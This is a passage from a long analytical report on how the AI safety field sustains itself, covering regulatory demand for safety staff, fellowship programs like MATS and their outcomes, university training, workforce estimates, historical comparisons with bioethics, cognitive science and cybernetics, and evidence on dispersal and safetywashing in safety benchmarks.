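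California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. These fixed thresholds will cover fewer leading models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Few companies train models this large. If 15 of them each hired 20 people to comply, the laws would support 300 jobs, compared with the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field. Some of those jobs would go to lawyers and people who write documentation. Legal requirements can probably sustain model testing, but they give companies much less reason to pay for research on alignment problems that no regulator has asked about.

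Federal demand is less predictable. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which the government can see leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare described this arrangement as a licensing system in practice. Developers now have a strong reason to employ people who can satisfy federal officials, but those officials can change what they want without asking Congress. The officials also need people who can assess a new model within weeks, but their main testing center has a budget of $10 million.

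By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

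The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies with the legal authority that METR's staff lack. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people, and insurers might then want their own safety experts. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

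None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. That is a change from June, when a bipartisan House proposal would have let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A company that had hired staff to comply with California's law could not have been sure that summer how long it would need them.

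### Which supports could survive a new government or the loss of a donor?

| Support | Who could end it | After a change of government | After losing the largest donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Has survived one, with a new name | Little affected |
| US center | The administration or Congress | Has survived one, but with less independence | Little affected |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Their donors | Little affected | Would probably shrink |
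| Embedded assessors | The companies that host them | Little affected | Would need other money |
| EU duties on developers | EU lawmakers | Very likely to survive | Unaffected |
| California's law | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Depends on Congress | Unaffected |

The European duties look the most durable. The Commission would have to propose their repeal, and the European Parliament and a large majority of member states would have to accept it, so no single election can remove them. Weak enforcement is a more likely danger, because the duties create little work if nobody checks compliance.

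Britain's institute is probably the strongest of the organizations that employ researchers. It has survived a change of governing party and at least two changes of prime minister, which few young government bodies manage without a law establishing them. Both major parties can take some credit for it. But it has not yet faced a government that wanted to cut it or a leading developer that refused to cooperate.

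The embedded assessors have the weakest position, despite having the best access. Their work would end if a company withdrew that access or a donor stopped paying their salaries. Public funding and a legal right of entry would remove both weaknesses, but would also expose evaluators to the political pressure that the American center already faces.

Congress could make the American center harder to abolish by establishing it in law, because a president would then need a vote in Congress to close it. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to do this and authorize the center's funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) also has a section on the center. Even with such a law, the president could leave the center without a permanent director, and Congress could authorize $100 million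 but continue to provide $10 million.

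## Do fellowships and degree programs supply AI safety's next generation?

Companies, institutes and regulators can create jobs for safety researchers, but someone has to train the people who fill them. In cybernetics, training mostly stopped when the university programs closed. AI safety relies heavily on training fellowships, in which a newcomer spends a few months working under an experienced researcher. Fellows usually leave with a research project and a reference, but no degree.

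### How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

The largest fellowship, MATS, runs in Berkeley and London. It began in the winter of 2021–22 with about five people from an introductory AI safety course. One of them, Ryan Kidd, is now its co-executive director and describes its history in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Both founders left early, but MATS, unlike most cybernetics programs, survived without them and has grown many times larger.

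MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a full-time program of 10 to 12 weeks, in which fellows develop a project with one or more mentors and gradually work more independently. Most mentors have other jobs, at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS is offering $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can then apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of those who apply get one. A fellow therefore gets at most about 15 months of supervised research, a quarter of the length of a five-year doctorate.

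MATS is difficult to get into. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 percent of all applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports between 878 and 1,454 applicants for each of the previous four rounds.

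In MATS's most popular track, experimental research, research skills count for half of an applicant's score, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is in a distant field. An applicant who scores 8 out of 10 on all three would therefore get a total of 8 with directly relevant research, but 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4 with research in a distant field. This discount is sensible for a program that lasts only three months, but it favors people who already have relevant experience.

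Applications are a poor guide to how well people do once they arrive. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three successive cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship to the ratings. This is partly because mentors rate only admitted applicants, so the differences between them are small. The ratings also seem to reflect one general impression more than separate skills. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

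Fellows gain credibility and connections as well as technical training. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the program had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Kidd says MATS gives people credibility without formally accrediting them, because employers trust the selection process and know the mentors. An employer outside the AI safety community may not know the process or the mentors, and would find a degree easier to interpret.

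### Other fellowships

Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship, in which its staff propose projects and fellows choose among them. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 percent of them have published work from their fellowship. Kidd thought the fellowship's admission rate was about 2 percent. Anthropic also recruits from the fellowship, so the program would probably shrink if the company stopped hiring.

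Other programs differ in length and purpose. SPAR is remote and part-time, which lets it take about 300 people at once. GovAI, ERA and Pivotal concentrate on research, while Talos focuses more on placing people in jobs. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, found that 21.5 percent of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. Adding up every program's alumni would therefore count many people more than once.

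### Do fellows stay in AI safety?

Most people who have tried to answer this question work for the fellowships. Kidd gave a figure for MATS in his interview, and the program has published a newer one. Richards summarizes a survey that MATS ran in 2024.

| Source | Fellows covered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards, 2024 | 72 alumni of MATS's first four programs | 78% in alignment, including 29% working independently | 54% of alumni did not answer |
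| The Cognitive Revolution, January 2026 | 446 MATS fellows | 80% in lasting AI safety jobs | Includes some people living on grants |
| MATS, late summer 2026 | MATS alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% in AI safety or security | Combines two kinds of work |
| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 80% in AI safety | Misses people who leave the fellowship off LinkedIn |
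| Anthropic, fall 2026 | Its own past fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Leaves out jobs elsewhere |

In the 2024 survey, 72 of about 157 alumni (46 percent) replied, and about 56 of those 72 worked on alignment. Because of the missing answers, the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others did, to 90 percent, if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but people who have left a field are usually less keen to answer surveys about it.

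The LinkedIn analysis has a similar problem, since it found only 218 MATS alumni when MATS counted 446. As one reader pointed out, someone who has left AI altogether has less reason to list the fellowship. The author used AI tools and quick personal judgments to decide who still worked in AI safety, and calls the 80 percent figure a rough indication.

The newest MATS figure is also lower than the one before it. In spring 2026, MATS said 80 percent of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Including 2025 alumni lowered the figure to 75 percent. This may be because they had less time to find work, or because suitable jobs had become scarcer.

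None of these figures measures how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. Fellowships choose talented people who already want to work in the field, and many of them would have found another way in. In an earlier MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

MATS already has a good comparison group in the 63 applicants whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 and whom it then put on its waiting list. In a few years, MATS could check how many of them work in AI safety, leaving out anyone who later got a place. If 75 percent of the fellows and 50 percent of the waiting list did, the fellowship would have raised the share by roughly 25 points. That estimate would be uncertain by about 14 points either way because the groups are small, and somewhat too high because mentors preferred the people who got offers. It would still be much better evidence than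 another survey of alumni.

### What universities offer

A degree in AI safety is hard to find. The guide *Math for AI safety* recommends MATS, SPAR, the ARENA engineering curriculum and a month-long course run by Iliad, but no degree. People who want a doctorate generally enroll in computer science or another established subject and look for a professor who works on safety.

Two British doctoral centers come closest to a degree program in AI safety. King's College London and Imperial College opened one in "safe and trusted" AI in 2019, and the University of York opened another, called SAINTS, in 2024. Both teach students in cohorts, using fixed-term government research grants. They define safety more broadly than most alignment researchers do. At York, for example, it includes showing that a robot or a driverless vehicle is safe enough to use.

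| University route | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral centers | King's and Imperial; York | Fixed-term government grants |
| Research center | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Mainly one professor, Stuart Russell |
| Individual supervisors | David Krueger, Montreal; Naomi Saphra, Boston University | Each professor's interests and grants |
| Single courses | Harvard, Stanford | An instructor who wants to teach them |
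| Grants for doctoral students | Cooperative AI Foundation | One foundation |
| Student groups | Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge | Volunteers and donors |

Single courses are much easier to start than degrees. Boaz Barak taught one on AI safety at Harvard in fall 2025, and Stanford has offered an introduction to the subject. But computer science students at both universities can graduate without taking these courses, so a department loses little if it drops one when the instructor stops teaching it.

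Student grants are useful but don't create a degree program. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes a fellowship that gives research budgets to doctoral students who study how AI systems interact with one another. The highest-ranked students can also get up to $40,000 a year on top of their other funding. Their degrees will still be in the subjects their universities already teach, and the foundation will have to pay again to support the next group.

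Universities seem to have enough interested students. Krueger told Transformer that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently, but Saphra, who studies interpretability, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Money for their supervisors is scarcer, because federal funding agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

Permanent professorships are the most durable posts in the table, because a professor with tenure can train students for thirty years, whatever donors decide. But the post belongs to a department, which can replace a retiring alignment researcher with someone who works on databases. AI safety will be more secure once departments need a safety specialist to teach courses they already require.

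### How many newcomers does the field need?

A field of N people that loses a fraction a of them each year needs aN newcomers who stay to remain the same size, and (a + g)N to grow by a fraction g. AI safety has about 1,100 people, by McAleese's count. Nobody knows how many leave each year, but if 10 percent do, the field needs 110 lasting newcomers a year to avoid shrinking. To grow by 21 percent a year, as the technical side has, it needs 0.31 × 1,100 = 341.

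The supply is harder to estimate. MATS gained 185 alumni between January and late summer 2026, and another cohort of the usual size would bring the year's total to about 300. Anthropic has had 200 fellows in about 20 months, or about 120 a year. The university figures are assumptions: 50 professors each graduate one safety researcher a year, and two doctoral centers each graduate 12.

| Route | People finishing each year | Share who stay | Lasting newcomers |
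|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 300 | 75% | 225 |
| Anthropic's fellowship | 120 | 35% | 42 |
| Individual professors | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Doctoral centers | 24 | 50% | 12 |
| Total | 494 | | 309 |

On these assumptions, the field gets nearly three times as many newcomers as it needs to stay the same size, but slightly fewer than it needs to keep growing at its recent rate. The two fellowships supply 86 percent of these newcomers. Universities supply 42 people a year, or 38 percent of the number needed to keep the field the same size.

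If both fellowships closed and nobody found another way in, the field would shrink to 420 people, about its size in 2022. At that size, the 10 percent leaving each year would equal the 42 who enter from universities. But some would find another way in. If a quarter of the 267 people who now enter through the fellowships did, they would add 67 to the universities' 42, almost exactly the 110 needed each year to replace those who leave. If 20 percent of the field left each year instead of 10, two thirds of the 267 would have to find another way in to keep the field at its current size. The missing comparison group is therefore important for judging how badly AI safety needs its fellowships.

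Many people probably enter by other routes, which are not in the table. The field grew by about 700 people between 2022 and 2025. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, and 80 percent of them is 357. Even if none of those 357 people had been in the field in 2022, they would account for only about half of the growth. Smaller fellowships supplied some of the others, and companies hired experienced engineers directly.

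Headcounts also don't measure experience. A person who has just finished a fellowship can't replace someone who has led a team for ten years. Kidd says organizations have money but struggle to hire because they want people who can soon manage others. One manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. Fellowships depend on the same scarce people as mentors, and MATS needs about 100 of them for 120 fellows.

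AI safety organizations also advertise few jobs for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open posts at eight safety organizations in June and found that 6 percent, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. It excluded the leading AI companies, and organizations fill many posts without advertising them. Still, the field may be training people faster than its nonprofits can give them a first job. Universities partly solve this problem by giving doctoral students several years of paid research before anyone expects them to lead a team.

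### How bioethics got into medical schools

Bioethics shows how a new field can get universities to pay for its teachers. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals over research on patients raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began studying these questions full-time, and foundations funded places for them to do so, according to Muehlhauser.

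The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which soon published the leading journal in bioethics. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Both centers resemble AI safety's donor-funded institutes, except that the Kennedy Institute trained graduate students from the start.

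Most American medical schools then began to require a course in medical ethics. None of the 94 that replied to a 1972 survey had such a requirement, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Since doctors had written no textbooks for the new courses, many instructors used one by two bioethicists. Hospitals also began to need the bioethicists' advice. The share of hospitals with an ethics committee rose from about 4 percent in 1983 to 60 percent in 1985, after a presidential commission had encouraged them. Three years later, the body that accredits hospitals began to expect one.

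A required course creates a steady need for teachers, and those teachers can also supervise research. If 200 computer science departments each hired one person to teach a compulsory course on AI safety, and each teacher trained one researcher every two years who stayed in the field, they would add 100 researchers a year. That would be almost enough to replace the people who leave each year, even if every fellowship closed.

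Bioethics had an opportunity that AI safety may not get. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that American doctors left a vacuum by refusing to take firm positions on ethics. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists remained less important. AI companies act more like the European societies, since they employ many of the safety experts and write their own safety rules. Computer scientists may also prefer to teach safety themselves in machine learning courses. Muehlhauser thinks the funders of bioethics did the obvious things and got lucky, so others who do the same shouldn't count on similar results.

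### Degrees without a common subject

Cognitive science, the study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, philosophers and others, established itself in universities, which cybernetics failed to do. It had a journal by 1977 and a professional society by 1979, and the University of California, San Diego, opened a department in 1986. Many universities now offer degrees in it. But Rafael Núñez and colleagues argued in *What Happened to Cognitive Science?* (2019) that it never became the unified science its founders wanted.

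They used four indicators. Two were the disciplines of authors published in the journal *Cognitive Science* and the other journals it cited or was cited by. Both suggested that psychology had largely absorbed the field. The other two were the subjects in which cognitive science teachers had taken their doctorates and the courses undergraduates had to take. Required courses differed strikingly between degree programs with the same name.

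Other cognitive scientists disputed the conclusion more than the data. Dedre Gentner titled a reply *Cognitive Science Is, and Should Be, Pluralistic*. In *Becoming Cognitive Science*, Robert Goldstone argued that the field still had a distinct question of what minds are and how they work, and that it could succeed by connecting pairs of disciplines without a theory everyone accepted. He conceded that the field was fragile and that psychology might absorb it.

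These replies make a persuasive case for the value of the research but a weaker one for the field's coherence, because students can't learn a common subject if every university teaches a different one. The history of cognitive science makes it unlikely that degrees alone would have led cyberneticians to agree on their field's fundamentals. Degrees probably would have kept the field alive, though, since cognitive science still has departments, students and a society that meets every year.

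AI safety's fellowships have a similar weakness. Kidd says MATS doesn't put much emphasis on broad knowledge when it selects fellows, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and he thinks this may be a mistake. He recommends that applicants take an introductory course first, so that they understand how a project fits into the field before they start it. MATS holds seminars for all its fellows, but they spend most of their time on one mentor's research program. A fellow who studies the inside of neural networks may learn little about policy or about controlling untrustworthy models.

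People planning a degree in AI safety would have to decide what every researcher in the field should know. They might fail to agree, as the cognitive scientists did, but they would learn how much the different parts of the field have in common.

### Is there time for degrees?

Many people in AI safety doubt that a degree program started now would produce graduates soon enough to matter. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing", as Jacob Hilton put it to Transformer, and a five-year doctorate would seem even less sensible. Fellowships can also change quickly. MATS added tracks on biosecurity and founding new organizations for its autumn 2026 program, while a university might take years to approve a new degree.

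The objection depends on forecasts that differ by several years. In January 2026, Kidd cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a median of mid-2033 for human-level AI and about a 20 percent chance of it by 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted 2030 to 2032, depending on the definition, and an average of several forecasting platforms was 2030. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the same forecasters might well give earlier dates today.

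A student who starts a five-year doctorate in fall 2027 will finish in 2032. That is two years too late if human-level AI arrives in 2030, the average across the platforms, and a year early if it arrives in 2033, the Metaculus median. That median also means an even chance that it will take longer. Under the longer forecasts, AI safety will need people with years of training in the 2030s, and it will have few of them if everyone plans for 2028.

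Short timelines are also a weaker argument against degrees than they seem, because doctoral students do research long before they graduate and a required course can reach hundreds of undergraduates within a year. Kidd, who thinks a great deal about short timelines, still advises many people to stay at university and finish a doctorate, because fellows with research experience do much better at MATS on average.

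If AI does most of the research, people will still have to decide what it should study and whether to believe the results. Kidd expects managers to be the most sought-after people in AI safety within a year or two, and thinks checking AI's work in critical situations will remain important. Deep knowledge of a subject helps with both. But AI may also become better than people at checking research, and then neither a fellowship nor a degree would prepare anyone for a long career in it.

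Donors can fund both fellowships and degree programs. If endowing a professorship costs $5 million, 20 would cost $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the field will have lost some money and some of those professors' time. If it takes until 2040, the 20 professors could have trained more than 200 researchers, at one a year each, without needing more salary money from the donor.

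## Is AI safety dispersing into machine learning and policy, and would that be a loss?

A field disperses when its people and ideas move into other fields and its shared identity, training and core questions lapse. The movement alone is not enough, since physicists have gone to work in finance for decades without physics losing anything essential. Cybernetics lost much more because the engineers who kept using its ideas did not train cyberneticians.

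If AI safety were dispersing as cybernetics did, its researchers would publish in general venues while the field's own venues declined, and they would stop using the name "AI safety". The core questions would lose their specialists, and outsiders would start rediscovering old results. There is some recent evidence on all four signs, though it is much better for the first than for the last.

### Safety papers at general conferences

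*Whose Safety?* used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers came from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 papers classified as AI safety, 97.1 percent appeared at the seven general conferences. In 2025, safety papers overtook ethics papers, by 1,282 to 1,213.

The count excludes specialist safety venues, so it could not have included forum posts or articles in the Alignment Journal. The 97.1 percent is therefore not evidence that safety researchers are abandoning their own venues for machine learning ones, and the founding of a new journal in 2026 suggests that they aren't.

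A separate count runs from 2019 into 2026 but covers only three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers there rose from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 8.3 percent at the first two conferences of 2026. A search of the same safety papers for links to known safety organizations, training programs and funders found at least one link in 5 of 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 (16 percent) from 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some connections, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the field's own organizations.

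AI safety is gaining contributors from a larger profession, and many of them may go back to other subjects when AI safety becomes less fashionable. In this respect it is more like Soviet cybernetics, where newcomers made the field bigger and its purpose vaguer, than American cybernetics, which lost members to larger professions.

### A stretched label

People in AI safety have broadened the label more than they have abandoned it. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British institute, describes how people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In the writer's view, they hoped to make their concern respectable by including ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but the term became too broad, so people popularized "AI existential safety" as a narrower one. Yarin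 Gal, who was also a research director at the institute, applied the broader term to himself but not the narrower one.

Governments have since taken the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history on LessWrong, treats this as part of a wider trend and cites Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving as another example. That example is weak, since neither name mentions safety. The conference counts can't show whether researchers are dropping the label too, because the language models sorted papers by subject, regardless of whether their authors used the label.

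### Rare specialties and rediscovered ideas

The topics of the conference papers are a more worrying sign. In *Whose Safety?*, 72 percent of the safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. In the separate count of three conferences, 101 papers, or 4.3 percent of the total, are on the same four topics. By either count, few of AI safety researchers' conference papers are about the dangers they most often describe to the public.

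These figures probably understate how much of this work exists. Each paper was counted under only one main topic, so a method for spotting deception inside a neural network would probably count as interpretability. Companies and nonprofit evaluators also publish many of their tests for dangerous behavior as reports, without submitting them to a conference.

Philosophical work has also shrunk as a share of the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts foundations and strategy at 67 percent of the field's events from 2005 to 2013, but only 6 percent from 2024 to 2026. This decline does not prove that the specialists left, because the number of events on foundations and strategy would have stayed the same if the total grew about elevenfold.

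The clearest example of rediscovery involves cybernetics itself. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) wrote, with human values in mind, that AI safety's problem space "is rediscovering cybernetics on new ground". Much alignment research assumes that people have definite preferences, which a machine could learn. A cybernetician would instead watch what the system does, let the people it affects object, and adjust it, without assuming that anyone could fully describe their values beforehand.

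This is more evidence that cyberneticians failed to pass on their ideas. If AI safety were dispersing in the same way, outsiders would be rediscovering its results. A researcher could look for this by checking whether later conference papers cite ideas that first appeared on the forums. Without such a check, the fourth sign remains untested.

### Separate circles of safety and ethics researchers

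AI safety has stayed mostly separate from at least one neighboring field, AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences since 2020 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, leaving out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 because those proceedings were not yet available. A language model then removed papers that had matched by accident. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

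The main analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of links between coauthors joined two people from the same camp. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than the other two because it counts each link between the camps only once, while the other two both count it. For every 100 links between the camps, the two lower figures imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so the share within camps is 491 ÷ 591, or 83.1 percent. If the same researchers had chosen coauthors without regard to camp, that share would have been about 51 percent.

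The divide is probably real, but the calculation has no third group for people who had worked on both subjects, and they made up 51 percent of the 4,564 regular authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of the 83.1 percent or assigned each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the camps fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having far more coauthors than everyone else. Their data on distance is more convincing. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

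Roytburg and Miller trace the divide partly to two complaints. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Some engineers find the ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Different methods may also keep the groups apart. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two communities together, so the gap may be wider elsewhere.

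This separation between AI safety and AI ethics is mildly reassuring about dispersal, because a field whose members mostly work with one another still has a community. But Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety researchers with people in the rest of machine learning, and AI safety could stay apart from ethics while merging with other fields.

### What makes research part of AI safety?

Whether researchers have left AI safety depends on what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions. The simplest, the "Safety Conception", includes any work meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The other two are narrower. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field mostly to disasters that future systems might cause, and the "Engineering Conception" limits it to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

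Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety people should adopt, regardless of how they use the term now. A good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce harm. Bostrom's theoretical arguments about machines seeking power have little in common with software that detects unusual inputs, except that both are meant to prevent harm. The Engineering Conception would exclude Bostrom's arguments, and the Catastrophic Conception would marginalize research on bias, misinformation and privacy.

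They argue that this matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. If a narrow definition keeps out people who could prevent serious harm, more harm will happen. They therefore favor the Safety Conception, and want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophes.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar conclusion from 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in which the most common concern was noisy or unusual data. They warn that treating AI safety as a fight against extinction may repel researchers with other motives, and may lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general. But they searched for variations of the words "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers about robustness.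 They also ended the search in November 2023, before most of the recent growth.

*Whose Safety?* makes a more specific case for a broad definition. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers it classified as safety research mention race in the abstract, and none names Black communities. This is partly because its sorting rules put most research on social bias in the ethics category. But the pattern appears even when safety measures cause the harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and presented this as an ethics problem.

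The choice of definition changes the size of the field enormously.

| Definition | Which papers in *Whose Safety?* fit | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: any harm from AI | Safety and ethics | 6,408 |
| Middle: risks from highly capable systems | Safety | 2,182 |
| Narrow: four topics closest to catastrophe | Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities, biological risks | 28 |

All three rows are approximate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably add research on the reliability of ordinary AI systems to the first row, and much of the interpretability work in the second is ultimately motivated by concern about catastrophe. Still, a researcher who moves from studying scheming to studying bias leaves the field only under the narrow definition, so a broad enough definition could make dispersal impossible to see.

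A shared aim may also be too little to hold a field together, as it was for the Macy group. Medicine thrives with a similarly broad aim, but it has specialties with their own training and jobs. If AI safety adopts the Safety Conception, it will need similar specialties, or the least-studied subjects could be overlooked among thousands of papers on more popular ones.

### Safetywashing

Growth in the number of safety papers could also be misleading if many of them are about making AI more capable. Presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety is called "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Researchers can do it without meaning to deceive anyone, because a more capable model often does better on safety tests too.

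Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this is so. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. The score gave more weight to the tests that best distinguished the models, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

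The measure is Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90 percent. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

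| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −50% |
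| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

A higher score means safer behavior on every row, so a negative correlation means that the more capable models behaved worse. About half of all the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by members of the same team.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in language models, while another had only 20.1 percent. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration only because its new model gets more answers right.

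The team concludes that safety specialists can leave a problem to other researchers if it shrinks as models become more capable, and should concentrate on the problems that remain or get worse. This lesson also applies to dispersal.

A reader of the summary objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the correlation might reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmark itself. Developers could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to compare. One of the researchers replied that correlations are only a starting point and may change with newer models or new safety techniques. The correlation could even rise if the most capable models all adopted a good safety method, so a high correlation can be a sign of successful safety research as well as of safetywashing.

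*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it has enough knowledge to help someone design a weapon. A model can become both more reliable in ordinary use and more dangerous when misused, so a single safety score would hide one of the changes.

Newer tests support the reader's caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a broad knowledge test. For the rate at which models correctly cleared harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested.

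The official R-Judge score is also flawed. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that calls every record unsafe would score 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five can tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Safetywashing is a real risk, but one correlation isn't enough to identify it. A rising score on a safety benchmark is good evidence of safety progress only if the benchmark measures the right behavior and capability gains alone can't explain the rise.

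### Influence or loss?

Some people would welcome dispersal as a form of influence. Feedback became a normal part of engineering after most engineers stopped talking about cybernetics, and family therapists kept using Bateson's ideas. In a 2016 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter quoted a list of subjects Wiener's work had affected and concluded that cybernetics was in use in seven fields, not zero. AI safety might succeed in the same way if every developer routinely tested for dangerous behavior. The work would then have far more people and money than a separate field could attract.

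A second commenter thought it misleading to say that cybernetics was doing well. Their physiology professor had taught the subject as the study of regulation, but told the class that no textbook took that approach. A third described cybernetics as an animal that other disciplines had dissected and partly digested, while "the original spirit which connected those parts together was lost".

The third commenter applied the comparison to the rationality movement, the community around LessWrong that tries to reason better and overlaps with AI safety. In a few decades, teachers, physicists or AI researchers might accept some lessons from MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. But they would forget the determination to keep improving that had connected those lessons. Business schools might well teach the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long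 tasks take, because a lecturer can explain it. The commenter expected them to ignore the skill of noticing one's own confusion, which people have to practice.

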